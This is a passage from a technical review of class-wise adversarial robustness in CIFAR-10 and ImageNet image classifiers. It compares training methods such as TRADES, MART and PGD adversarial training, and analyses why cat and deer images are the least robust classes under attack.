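| Training method | 1/T | Mean | Cat | Deer | Relative standard deviation |
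|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 2 | 52.1 → 51.8% | 25.3 → 25.2% | 36.7 → 33.9% | 0.29 → 0.30 |
| TRADES | 5 | 56.3 → 54.6% | 29.4 → 26.2% | 40.6 → 35.6% | 0.29 → 0.31 |
| MART | 5 | 58.2 → 54.3% | 35.4 → 26.3% | 37.7 → 27.5% | 0.26 → 0.32 |
| HE | 50 | 60.7 → 50.4% | 34.5 → 17.6% | 47.9 → 23.0% | 0.25 → 0.38 |

Cat and deer together account for 46% of the extra successes against TRADES, 49% against MART and 41% against HE, compared with 20% if they were spread evenly over the ten classes. The results for the network with PGD adversarial training barely change, except on deer, because its probabilities are already fairly concentrated.

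The stronger attack changes which defence looks best for cats. Under ordinary PGD, MART, HE and TRADES beat PGD adversarial training on cats by 10, 9 and 4 points. Under the stronger attack, MART and TRADES are each 1 point ahead, and HE is nearly 8 points behind. By relative standard deviation across classes, HE goes from the most even of the four methods to the least even, and PGD adversarial training goes from nearly the least even to the most even.

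### Other groups' networks and AutoAttack

Other groups' measurements of the gap under PGD agree well. For an 18-layer residual network with PGD adversarial training, *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports PGD-20 accuracy of 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats, a gap of 50.7 points. Tian and colleagues found a gap of 52.8 points in a network of that size, and the figures of Xu and colleagues give 48 to 50 points. *GF-Score*, which scores confidence margins without running an attack, also ranks cats as the least robust class in 13 of 17 published CIFAR-10 models.

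Papers usually report AutoAttack results as an average and a worst class, often for baselines against which they compare a proposed remedy. Two such papers are included here. Li and Liu (2023) trained TRADES networks of two sizes in *WAT*, and Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) covered both standard methods in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*. The table gives only the baselines, which use no fairness method. The PGD attack takes 20 steps in Jin and colleagues' paper and 100 in the other two papers.

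| Source | Network | Training method | PGD: mean | PGD: worst class | AutoAttack: mean | AutoAttack: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* | ResNet-18 | PGD adversarial training | 49.6% | 22.0% | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | PGD adversarial training | – | – | 47.4% | 12.9% |
| *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* | ResNet-18 | TRADES | 52.6% | 28.5% | 49.5% | 24.5% |
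| Li and Liu | ResNet-18 | TRADES | 51.7% | 25.2% | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | – | – | 49.1% | 20.7% |
| Li and Liu | WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 53.7% | 23.3% | 51.2% | 20.9% |
| Jin and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 55.3% | 27.1% | 52.5% | 23.2% |

Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers worst-class accuracy by 2.4 to 4.0 points in these rows. The drop is 4.2 to 6.4 points in four more pairs from Zhao and colleagues, who used each training method on a ResNet-18 and the smaller MobileNet-v2. The worst class loses more points than the mean in eight of the nine pairs, and about the same number in the ninth, the larger network of Li and Liu. A given drop is also proportionally about twice as large for a class that starts near 25% as for a mean near 50%.

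The relative spread also grows with the strength of the attack. For the ResNet-18 with PGD adversarial training, Zhao and colleagues report a relative standard deviation of 0.28 under FGSM, 0.33 under PGD, 0.35 under CW and 0.39 under AutoAttack. Part of that increase comes from the falling mean, but the standard deviation also rises, from 16.0 to 17.9 points. The variances that Li and Liu give for their smaller TRADES network imply a smaller rise in standard deviation, from 15.8 points under PGD to 16.7 under AutoAttack. PGD results therefore make the weak classes look slightly better than they are, even for ordinary adversarial training, where PGD works comparatively well.

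Jin and colleagues report 12.9% for PGD adversarial training, the lowest worst-class robust accuracy among these baselines. The attack only partly explains this figure, because the network's worst class also had only 55.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 65.4% in the comparable network from *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*. If the same class in each network has the lowest accuracy on both clean and attacked images, about 23% of that class's correctly classified images survived AutoAttack in the first network and 29% in the second. The two networks' average robust accuracies are nevertheless within half a point of each other.

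Averages for the larger networks vary more. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 49.3% under AutoAttack for a TRADES WideResNet-34-10, about 3 points below Jin and colleagues' figure for the same architecture and method. A worst-class result for TRADES is hard to interpret without the same network's average.

These baselines and the AutoAttack results of Wei and colleagues, Yue and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues provide five groups' comparisons of TRADES with PGD adversarial training on 18-layer networks. TRADES had higher robust accuracy on the worst class in all five, with a median lead of 5.7 points. This is stronger evidence of an advantage for TRADES than the single pair of WideResNets, where its lead on cats nearly vanished under Temperature-PGD.

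The larger spread of TRADES does not replicate consistently in the results of Zhao and colleagues. With ResNet-18, TRADES has the smaller standard deviation under both PGD (15.6 points against 16.4) and AutoAttack (16.9 against 17.9). With MobileNet-v2, its standard deviation is slightly larger under PGD and smaller under AutoAttack.

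## Comparison with standard training

Papers on class-wise robustness often report that adversarial training widens the accuracy gap between classes. How far this is true depends on which accuracies are compared. Some papers test both the adversarially trained network and the standard one on clean images. Others compare the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy with the standard network's clean accuracy, and a few attack both networks with the same budget.

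### Clean accuracy of both networks

Xu and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard training and another with adversarial training, then recorded each model's errors on unmodified images. The table shows the two classes with the highest error and the two with the lowest error under standard training.

| Class | Clean error, standard training | Clean error, PGD adversarial training | Increase in points | Error multiplied by |
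|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 3.1 |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 2.7 |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The gap in clean error between automobiles and cats roughly triples, from 9.5 points under standard training to 28.7 under adversarial training. The paper gives three different figures for the clean error on cats under adversarial training: 34.8% in this table, 33.8% in another and 32.8% in the text. With the lowest figure, the gap is 26.7 points.

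Xu and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training hurts the hard classes most holds in percentage points, but the error rate for automobiles, the easiest class, grew by a slightly larger factor than the error rate for cats. The claim in their abstract that naturally trained models do not have this disparity between classes on clean images is too strong, because the standard network misclassified cats six times as often as automobiles. The difference in percentage points is small only because both error rates are low.

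The gap between classes widens similarly in other networks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the worst class of a standard ResNet-56 was about 9 points below the network's average clean accuracy of 92.9%. After adversarial training, the average was 78.9% and the worst class was about 30 points below it. In Xu and colleagues' results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits, the gap between the digits 1 and 8 grew from 3.4 to 13.6 points.

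The size of the clean gap is less certain because it varies between training runs. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) trained a ResNet-18 three times with PGD adversarial training. Clean accuracy in the worst class averaged 57.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, while overall clean accuracy varied by only 0.7 points.

### Robust accuracy against clean accuracy

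The largest reported increases come from comparing each network on the task it was trained for. Tian and colleagues made this comparison on six datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, with only 500 labelled training images per class. The figures for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet appear to cover the twelve classes sampled at random elsewhere in the paper.

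| Dataset | Gap, standard (clean) | Gap, adversarial (robust) | Variance, standard (clean) | Variance, adversarial (robust) | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.11 | 2.71 | 25 |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 | 2.78 | 110.25 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 | 10.75 | 284.43 | 26 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 | 151.98 | 250.06 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 115.62 | 212.82 | 1.8 |
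| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 | 501.70 | 637.21 | 1.3 |

The paper reports a 28-fold increase in variance on CIFAR-10 in its text, but a 26-fold increase in its table. The increase is much smaller on STL-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the variance less than doubles.

The multiples depend heavily on the starting variance. Class accuracies lie between 0 and 100%, so their variance cannot exceed 2,500 squared points, the value when half the classes score 0% and half score 100%. A 26-fold increase from the starting variance on STL-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet would exceed that limit. In squared points, the increases on SVHN, STL-10 and CIFAR-100 are almost the same, at 107, 98 and 97, although the multiples are 40, 1.6 and 1.8. The increase on CIFAR-10 is still much larger, at 274.

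The standard network's accuracy also differs between datasets. On STL-10, its best and worst classes are 36 points apart, so its accuracy on the worst class cannot be above 64%. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 11 points, so its accuracy on the worst class could be as high as 89%. The large multiples all occur on datasets where standard training can bring accuracy on every class close to 100%.

Comparing a standard model's accuracy on clean images with an adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack changes both the training method and the test. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the gap between automobiles and cats on clean images is 9.5 points with standard training and 28.7 with adversarial training. Attacking the adversarially trained model widens the gap to 48.4 points, so the training method and the attack each account for about half of the increase.

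### Both networks under the same attack

Xu and colleagues found that after standard training, robust error under a PGD attack at 8/255 was 100% in all ten classes, so there was no gap between classes. Adversarial training lowered this error by 65.7 percentage points for automobiles and 17.3 for cats. It created a gap by improving some classes much more than others, without making any class less robust. On clean images, adversarial training reduced accuracy in every class, and most for cats.

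The standard network has a gap of zero only because the attack is strong enough to defeat it on every image. Pethick and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network at several budgets and found unequal accuracies across classes. They conclude that adversarial training does not cause the weakness of some classes, and that the inequality under attack seems to be a feature of the dataset. They also say that adversarial training greatly worsens the gap, which is compatible because training could enlarge an inequality it did not create. However, they compare robust accuracy after adversarial training with clean accuracy after standard training, so this does not show that adversarial training widens the gap at a budget both networks can partly withstand.

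Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, studied the same inequality without fixing a budget. For an image $x$, let $d_\theta(x)$ be the distance to the nearest point where the network's prediction changes. For each class $c$, they plotted the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that lie further than $\tau$ from such a point:

$$\hat I_c(\tau) = \frac{\big|\{(x,y) : y = c,\; h_\theta(x) = y,\; d_\theta(x) > \tau\}\big|}{N_c} .$$

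At $\tau = 0$ the curve gives essentially the class's clean accuracy, and at larger values it gives robust accuracy at a budget of $\tau$. Nanda and colleagues measured distance with the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line distance between two images, so their budgets do not correspond to 8/255.

Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so the distance from an image to the decision boundary can be calculated exactly. With this model, some classes were clearly easier or harder to attack than the rest, most visibly in CIFAR-100. For five convolutional networks with standard training, estimates of the distances came from two attacks, DeepFool and a version of CW. The estimates covered 151 groups of images from five datasets, most of them classes and some defined by attributes such as gender. In 94% of the 755 combinations of group and network, both attacks gave the same result for whether the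 group was more or less robust than the other images. In more than 80% of combinations, the direction of this difference was the same after one epoch as at the end of training, though these networks had already been trained on ImageNet.

Some groups were weak in every network, while others were weak only in some. Nanda and colleagues conclude that both the data and the learned decision boundary contribute to the inequality. This supports Pethick and colleagues' view that the inequality does not begin with adversarial training, but it allows for a larger influence from the network itself.

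### Would any less accurate network have a wider gap?

Adversarial training lowers average accuracy, which can by itself widen the gap between classes. Classes at 98% and 89% accuracy cannot be far apart because both are close to the ceiling, but they would have room to separate if the network got worse at everything. Xu and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with a mathematical example in which two classes follow Gaussian distributions with different spreads. In that example, robust training improves accuracy on the compact class and reduces it on the spread-out one. This result depends on the example's assumptions. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave both classes the same spread, and in their model robustness opens a gap only when one class is more common.

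The objection can also be tested on the real networks by measuring accuracy on a scale with no ceiling. For a class with accuracy $p$, the log-odds are

$$L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

At 50% accuracy the log-odds are 0, at 90% they are 2.2 and at 99% they are 4.6. If training or an attack lowers the log-odds of every class by the same amount, the gap between two classes stays the same in log-odds but changes in percentage points. The percentage-point gap is widest when the accuracies are near 50%.

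Xu and colleagues did not make this calculation. The log-odds below come from applying the formula to their published error rates.

| Difference between classes | Standard, clean | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile minus cat, points | 9.5 | 28.7 | 48.4 |
| Automobile minus cat, log-odds | 1.94 | 2.11 | 2.21 |
| Ship minus dog, points | 6.5 | 20.5 | 25.6 |
| Ship minus dog, log-odds | 1.12 | 1.68 | 1.05 |

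The accuracy gap between automobiles and cats grows fivefold in percentage points but only 14% in log-odds. The standard network's odds of being right (correct answers per wrong answer) are about 7 times as high for automobiles as for cats. For the adversarially trained network, they are about 8 times as high on clean images and 9 times as high under attack.

Suppose the log-odds of a correct prediction fell by the same amount for every class in the standard network, until its average accuracy matched the adversarially trained network's. The gap between automobiles and cats would then be 24 percentage points at the clean average and 45 at the robust average. The adversarially trained network's observed gaps are 28.7 and 48.4 points.

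The accuracy gap between ships and dogs changes less regularly. On clean images, adversarial training widens it by half in log-odds, so the training seems to have lowered accuracy more for dogs than for ships. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's gap is slightly smaller than the standard network's gap on clean images.

These differences have considerable sampling error. The standard network misclassified only about 18 of 1,000 automobiles, so a few more or fewer errors would noticeably change the log-odds. The figure of 1.94 has a standard error of about 0.26. The changes to 2.11 and 2.21 are no larger than their standard errors, if the errors of the two networks are independent. The increase from 1.12 to 1.68 for ships and dogs is a little over twice its standard error.

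The standard deviation across all ten classes is a steadier measure. The next table shows it for three pairs of networks, calculated from Xu and colleagues' full results. WRN-28 is a wide residual network with 28 layers.

| Dataset and network | Unit | Standard, clean | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | Points | 2.8 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | Log-odds | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
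| CIFAR-10, WRN-28 | Points | 2.4 | 7.3 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28 | Log-odds | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | Points | 1.1 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | Log-odds | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Most of the widening disappears on the log-odds scale, but some remains in every pair. From standard clean accuracy to adversarial robust accuracy, the spread in log-odds grows by 30 to 40% on CIFAR-10 and by nearly 60% on SVHN, while the spread in percentage points grows roughly six to nine times. The objection is therefore largely right about the increases in points, but it does not explain all of the inequality.

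In the remaining widening, the hardest classes do not consistently lose the most. In both CIFAR-10 networks, deer loses the most log-odds between standard clean accuracy and adversarial robust accuracy, although it was only moderately difficult for the standard networks. Dogs, the second-hardest class for the standard networks, lose less than automobiles, the easiest.

The result depends partly on the choice of scale, and log-odds are one of several reasonable options. Another common scale, the probit, converts each accuracy to the matching position on a normal curve. It would be the natural choice if each image had a safety margin, the margins were normally distributed with the same spread in every class, and training or an attack reduced them all by the same amount. On the probit scale, the gap between automobiles and cats grows from 0.89 to 1.16 on clean images and to 1.35 under attack,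 an increase of about half. That is still far less than fivefold, but much larger than the 14% increase in log-odds.

The gap in percentage points matters whichever scale is used, because an attacker who can choose the image benefits from it whatever its cause. The calculation also cannot be used to compare the two networks at 8/255, because the log-odds of 0% accuracy are minus infinity.

### The same comparisons on ImageNet

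More recent figures for ImageNet cover all 1,000 classes and allow all three comparisons with one pair of networks. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned a copy of a ResNet-50 that had standard training, using PGD adversarial training for ten epochs. Their perturbation budget was 0.03, just under 8/255 and nearly twice the usual ImageNet budget. They measured clean accuracy with the original labels and with ReaL, a corrected set that allows more than one right label per image.

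| Test | Standard: mean error | Standard: standard deviation across classes | Adversarial: mean error | Adversarial: standard deviation across classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, original labels | 20.9% | 15.7 | 32.2% | 17.8 |
| Clean images, ReaL labels | 19.4% | 12.8 | 29.0% | 15.2 |
| PGD with 40 steps | 94.1% | 4.7 | 70.3% | 15.8 |

On clean images, adversarial training increases the standard deviation of accuracy across classes by 14% with the original labels and 19% with the corrected ones. Under PGD, it more than triples the standard deviation. But the standard deviation is almost the same for the standard network's clean accuracy (15.7 points) and the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy (15.8 points). On CIFAR-10, the same comparison gave a 26-fold increase in variance.

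Correcting the labels reduces the spread for both networks, so faulty or ambiguous labels explain part of the apparent inequality on ImageNet. They do not explain the widening, which is slightly larger with the corrected labels.

With 50 test images per class, sampling error also adds to the spread. Subtracting it leaves a spread of 14.7 points for the standard network and 16.7 for the adversarially trained one on the original labels, an increase of 13%. The lower average accuracy after adversarial training could explain the whole increase. Amerehi and Healy's table does not list individual classes, but if the classes' log-odds are normally distributed, the corrected figures imply a spread in log-odds of about 0.96 after standard training and 0.86 after adversarial training. On this scale the classes became slightly more even, unlike those of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. One reason may be that the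 adversarially trained network started from the standard network's weights and was fine-tuned only briefly.

The PGD results are less reliable than the clean ones. The standard network kept about 6% accuracy at a budget where a strong attack normally leaves almost none, which suggests that the attack missed some adversarial examples. Amerehi and Healy also tested a variant of adversarial training that adds an extra label marking the images as altered. This variant reduced the clean standard deviation to 16.8 points and the error under PGD to 32.7%. The implied robust accuracy of 67% is more than twice the 30% that ordinary adversarial training gave the same architecture, which is a suspiciously large gain from a change of labels. An attack adapted to the extra labels would probably lower this robust accuracy and could also change the spread between classes.

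## Which classes are weak, and how stable the pattern is

In most published CIFAR-10 networks, cat is the weakest class under attack. Deer, dog and bird are the next weakest, with similar accuracy, and vehicles are usually the most robust.

### The order of the classes

Tian and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on four WideResNets, each trained with a different method. Automobile had the highest accuracy and cat the lowest in all 20 combinations. These 20 results are not fully independent, because they come from four networks and one test set. Some of the margins are also tiny. Under the CW attack, the MART network scored 39.5% on cats and 41.0% on both deer and dogs, with only 200 images per class.

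The order of the other weak classes is not settled. With PGD adversarial training, the accuracies of deer, dog and bird under PGD-20 are within 2.4 points of each other, and the difference between any two has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The second-weakest class is deer with PGD adversarial training and MART, and bird with TRADES and HE. The order of the strong classes also varies. With MART and HE, airplane falls below horse and frog.

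The division into four weak and six strong classes is much more stable. In all four networks, every strong class has accuracy at least 13 points higher than every weak class under PGD-20.

### How similar the pattern is between networks

Benz and colleagues measured how closely the pattern of strong and weak classes agrees between networks. Let $d_c$ be the accuracy of class $c$ minus the mean over all classes in one network, and $d'_c$ the same quantity in another. The cosine similarity of the two patterns is

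$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{\sum_c d_c\, d'_c}{\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_c {d'_c}^2}} .$$

The similarity equals 1 when the networks have the same pattern, even if the differences between classes are larger in one of them, and it is near 0 when the patterns are unrelated. Because the formula uses deviations from the mean, it is the same as the ordinary correlation coefficient. Benz and colleagues do not state that they subtracted the mean before calculating the similarity, but without this step their lowest value, 0.64 on MNIST, would be impossible, because any two networks with accuracies near 99% in every class would have a similarity of almost 1.

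| What differs between the networks | Dataset | Training | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | MNIST | Standard | 0.64 |
| Architecture | SVHN | Standard | 0.84 on average |
| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | Standard | above 0.93 |
| Architecture | CIFAR-100 | Standard | above 0.83 |
| Architecture | ImageNet | Standard | above 0.88 |
| Optimizer, learning-rate schedule or weight decay | CIFAR-10 | Standard | above 0.97 |
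| Architecture | ImageNet | Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget of 3 | above 0.92 |

All of these figures concern accuracy on clean images, and only the last row is for adversarially trained networks. They are therefore good evidence that the same classes are hard for different networks to recognise, but only indirect evidence about which classes are easy to attack.

The low value on MNIST is probably due to noise. The variance Tian and colleagues report for a standard MNIST network corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points between the digits' accuracies, about the same as the sampling error of a single digit's accuracy. With so little real difference between classes, the pattern cannot match closely between two networks.

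On ImageNet, noise may instead raise the similarity, because every network is tested on the same 50 images per class. A class whose test images happen to be unusually hard will look weak in every network, so part of the agreement between networks may come from the choice of test images.

Benz and colleagues infer from the last row that adversarially trained networks learn similar features. But adversarial training also widens the differences in accuracy between classes, so random variation matters less, and this alone raises the similarity between networks.

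Applying the same formula to the robust accuracies that Tian and colleagues measured with PGD-20 gives a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 for every pair of training methods. The four networks share one architecture, so this tests only the effect of changing the training method. *GF-Score* covers a wider range of networks and reports that cat is the weakest class in 13 of 17 models, but this count identifies only the weakest class.

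Benz and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from the dataset. They also trained networks on two artificial datasets, one containing mainly features that survive an attack and the other mainly features that do not, and found differences between classes on both. Their evidence is strong, but all the networks they compared were convolutional, so a bias shared by convolutional networks could also explain the pattern.

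Which classes are weakest depends partly on how the images are changed. When Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-56 on images with natural corruptions such as frost or pixelation, dog was usually the weakest class. Giving weak classes more weight during training can also change the ranking. When Benz, Zhang and colleagues did this for a network with standard training in *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, dog rose from relatively weak to above average, while cat remained the worst.

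### Deer under two kinds of attack

Deer is often not especially hard to recognise without an attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), who introduced RobustBench, found that clean and robust accuracy generally correlate well across classes, but that accuracy on deer drops sharply in models trained and attacked under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Models trained and attacked under $\ell_2$ do not show this drop, although their differences between classes are otherwise similar to those of the $\ell_\infty$ models.

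Tian and colleagues' results show the same drop under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with accuracy under the transfer attack as a proxy for clean accuracy. The table gives results for the network trained adversarially with PGD.

| Class | Transfer attack | PGD-20 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 78.9% | 36.7% | 42.2 |
| Bird | 71.0% | 39.1% | 31.9 |
| Dog | 69.2% | 38.6% | 30.6 |
| Cat | 68.3% | 25.3% | 43.0 |

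On clean images, accuracy for deer is 8 to 10 points higher than for bird and dog, but under attack it is slightly lower than for both. Accuracy for cat is already low on clean images and also drops a lot under attack.

Under $\ell_\infty$, the attacker can change every value in the image by up to 8 levels. RobustBench's $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, this budget allows a change of only about 2.3 levels per value, but the attacker can instead change a few values by much more.

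Croce and colleagues suggest that the features of deer may be particularly sensitive to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A network that recognises deer by faint patterns across the whole picture would be vulnerable to them, but Croce and colleagues did not test this mechanism. The $\ell_2$ test is also easier overall. One RobustBench model scores 62.8% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while another with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture scores 78.8% under $\ell_2$ attacks. A larger $\ell_2$ budget might therefore produce the same drop.

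### Where attacked cats go

A confusion matrix counts the images for each pair of true and predicted classes. Tian and colleagues drew one for each of six datasets under attack and found them roughly symmetric, meaning that if a network often mistakes class A for class B, it also often mistakes B for A. The confused classes usually look alike, such as 6 and 8 among the SVHN digits or cat and dog in CIFAR-10. Networks rarely confuse animals with vehicles. Benz and colleagues found a similar symmetry on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 most of the confusion was between classes in the same superclass.

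Tian and colleagues also counted the labels that a TRADES network gave to the 1,000 cat images in the test set under a Temperature-PGD attack. The last column shows the results after they replaced the background of every cat image with white.

| Predicted label | Clean images | Attacked images | Attacked images, white background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 | 403 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 | 136 |
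| Frog | 64 | 139 | 116 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 | 80 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 | 72 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 | 38 |
| Any of the four vehicles | 42 | 97 | 155 |

The attack multiplies the number of errors by 2.5 but barely changes which classes the network wrongly predicts. Dog accounts for 30% of the wrong predictions on clean images and 34% under attack. The five other animal classes, including dog, together account for 86% and 87%.

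Attacked cats are most often misclassified as dogs, but this confusion cannot by itself explain why cats are weaker than dogs. If it were symmetric, it would cause the same number of errors in both classes. The same network classified 43.0% of attacked dogs correctly, which leaves 570 errors. If 254 of these were labelled cat, matching the 254 cats labelled dog, 316 dogs would be misclassified as one of the other eight classes, compared with 484 cats. The difference between the two classes would then come entirely from cats being confused more often with frogs, deer and other classes.

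Looking similar to another class does not always make a class weak. Tian and colleagues found strong links between automobile and truck and between airplane and ship, but automobile is the most robust class in all of their networks.

### Three experiments on the cat class

Tian and colleagues removed one class at a time from the training set and retrained the network. Of the 200 cats that the original network had labelled as dogs under attack, 119 became robust when the network was trained without dogs. The other 81 could presumably still be pushed into another wrong class. The 119 images are 12% of the test cats, and the gap between cat and the next-weakest class is also about 12 points in the larger network with PGD adversarial training.

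The dog class contributes a good deal to cat's weakness, but removing it would probably not make cat a strong class. The true effect may be smaller than 12 points, because removing any class makes the task easier and some images near a decision boundary become robust whenever a network is retrained. Retraining with dogs included would show how many of the 119 images would have changed anyway.

In the second experiment, Tian and colleagues kept dogs in the training set but lowered the TRADES weight $\beta$ from 6 to 0.5 for dogs, leaving it at 6 for every other class. This weakens the penalty for unstable predictions on dogs, so the boundary can move closer to dogs and further from cats.

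Under Temperature-PGD, the change raised robust accuracy by 7.4 points for cats and lowered it by 8.9 points for dogs. This nearly closed the gap between the two classes but slightly lowered their combined accuracy. The experiment supports the idea that the two classes compete for the same region of image space. It does not show that cats can become more robust without other classes becoming less robust.

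Tian and colleagues noticed that the cats with the most robust predictions tended to have pure white backgrounds, so they put a white background behind every cat in the test images, without changing the network. Robust accuracy on the cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The number of attacked cat images labelled as dogs fell by 118.

This is the largest gain of the three and the hardest to interpret. Tian and colleagues chose white after looking at the same test images, and they changed the backgrounds of only the cat images. The network may have learned to associate white backgrounds with cats, in which case it would also mistake dogs on white backgrounds for cats more often. Changing the backgrounds of all ten classes would test this. With white backgrounds, the network labelled more attacked cats as vehicles (155 instead of 97), so the change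 did not simply make the animal easier to see.

In a more controlled test, Tian and colleagues gave the handwritten digits of MNIST coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour, and trained and attacked the network at a budget of 0.5. Under attack, the network confused digits that shared a background. This shows that backgrounds can determine which classes a network confuses under attack, at least when colour and class are perfectly linked. The link between background and class is much looser in CIFAR-10.

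Combining the white background with the lower weight for dogs raised cat accuracy by 17.3 points, to 43.5%. This is less than the sum of the separate gains, 21.5 points, probably because both changes mainly prevent confusion with dogs.

### Cats among animals and among vehicles

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, tested the role of the other classes more directly. They trained one TRADES network on cats, dogs, horses, deer and birds, and another on the same cat images plus the four vehicle classes. Under a strong attack, cat was the weakest of the five classes in the first network and the strongest in the second.

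Accuracy on cat images therefore depends on which other classes the network has to distinguish them from. The second network can recognise a cat simply by detecting an animal, which makes the result less surprising. The result doesn't explain why accuracy is lower for cats than for the other animals when all of them are present.

Lee and colleagues measured the distance between classes inside a network. The last layer before the output turns each image into a list of numbers, and averaging the lists for a class gives its centre. Classes whose centres were closer to the others tended to have lower robust accuracy. The spread of images around their own centre showed no apparent correlation with robust accuracy. This fits the confusion counts, in which cat images are mistaken for several other animals. But the distances come from the trained network, and a network that confuses cats with dogs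 will tend to place them close together, so a short distance may result from the confusion rather than cause it.

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical model with two classes. In each coordinate, the centres are $(1+\alpha)\eta$ apart. One class has spread $\sigma > 1$ and the other has spread 1. The strongest attack with budget $\epsilon$ moves each class towards the other by $\epsilon$, which reduces half the distance between the centres to

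$$g = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\eta - \epsilon .$$

An attack therefore has the same effect as moving the classes closer together. Lee and colleagues prove that the wider class has the higher error and that the difference in error grows as the distance shrinks. In this model, however, the inequality requires the classes to have different spreads, because the distance between two classes is the same for both and cannot by itself make one weaker. The model explains why closeness makes an existing inequality worse, but not why distance should matter more than spread across the ten real classes.

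The training method DAFA gives weak classes more weight and a larger training budget, and takes both mainly from similar classes. On CIFAR-10, it raised worst-class accuracy from 21.3% to 30.5% and lowered the average only from 49.8% to 49.1%. The class-balancing method FRL, which adjusts classes according to their accuracy without regard to similarity, reached 25.8% in the worst class with an average of 44.7%. This suggests that taking robustness from similar classes works better, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

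### Classes that attract other classes' images

Class-wise accuracy counts the cats that a network mislabels. It does not count the other images that the network labels as cats. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, proposed the class false positive score for this second kind of error:

$$\mathrm{CFPS}(c) = \frac{\#\{i : h_\theta(x_i) = c,\; y_i \ne c\}}{\#\{i : h_\theta(x_i) \ne y_i\}} .$$

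The score for class $c$ is the share of all errors in which the network assigns the label $c$. The scores add up to 1, so the average over CIFAR-10's ten classes is 10%.

Medi and colleagues calculated the score for adversarially trained networks with six architectures. On clean images, airplane and cat had comparatively high scores. Bird, deer and dog had low scores, although their accuracy was the lowest. Under PGD at 8/255, deer had the fewest correct predictions, and the networks labeled many images from other classes as "cat".

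The low accuracy of deer agrees with the RobustBench results, but most other studies find that cat has the lowest accuracy, both on clean images and under attack. The studies could disagree because some networks assign the label "cat" more readily than others. A network that assigns it readily gains accuracy on cats, and its weakness appears in the false positive score. Benz and colleagues found an extreme case in images with added random noise, where frog had strikingly high accuracy because the network labelled so many of the images as frogs.

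Low accuracy on cats helps an attacker who wants to hide a cat, while an attacker who wants another object to pass as a cat benefits if the network assigns that label easily. Medi and colleagues tested the second kind of attack on a ResNet-50 with a small perturbation budget of 2/255, and found that attacks aimed at the label "cat" succeeded more often than attacks aimed at "deer".

They suggest that cats vary so much in appearance that the region labelled "cat" borders on almost every other class. Lee and colleagues found that a class's spread is unrelated to its robust accuracy. That finding doesn't directly contradict the explanation, because it concerns how often a class's own images are misclassified under attack, but it is a reason to test the explanation before relying on it.

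### Are cats harder for people?

If people also struggled with the cat pictures, the images would be partly responsible for the weakness. This is plausible because CIFAR-10 pictures are small and often unclear. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 labels for the 10,000 test images, about 51 per image, from 2,571 people with no time limit.

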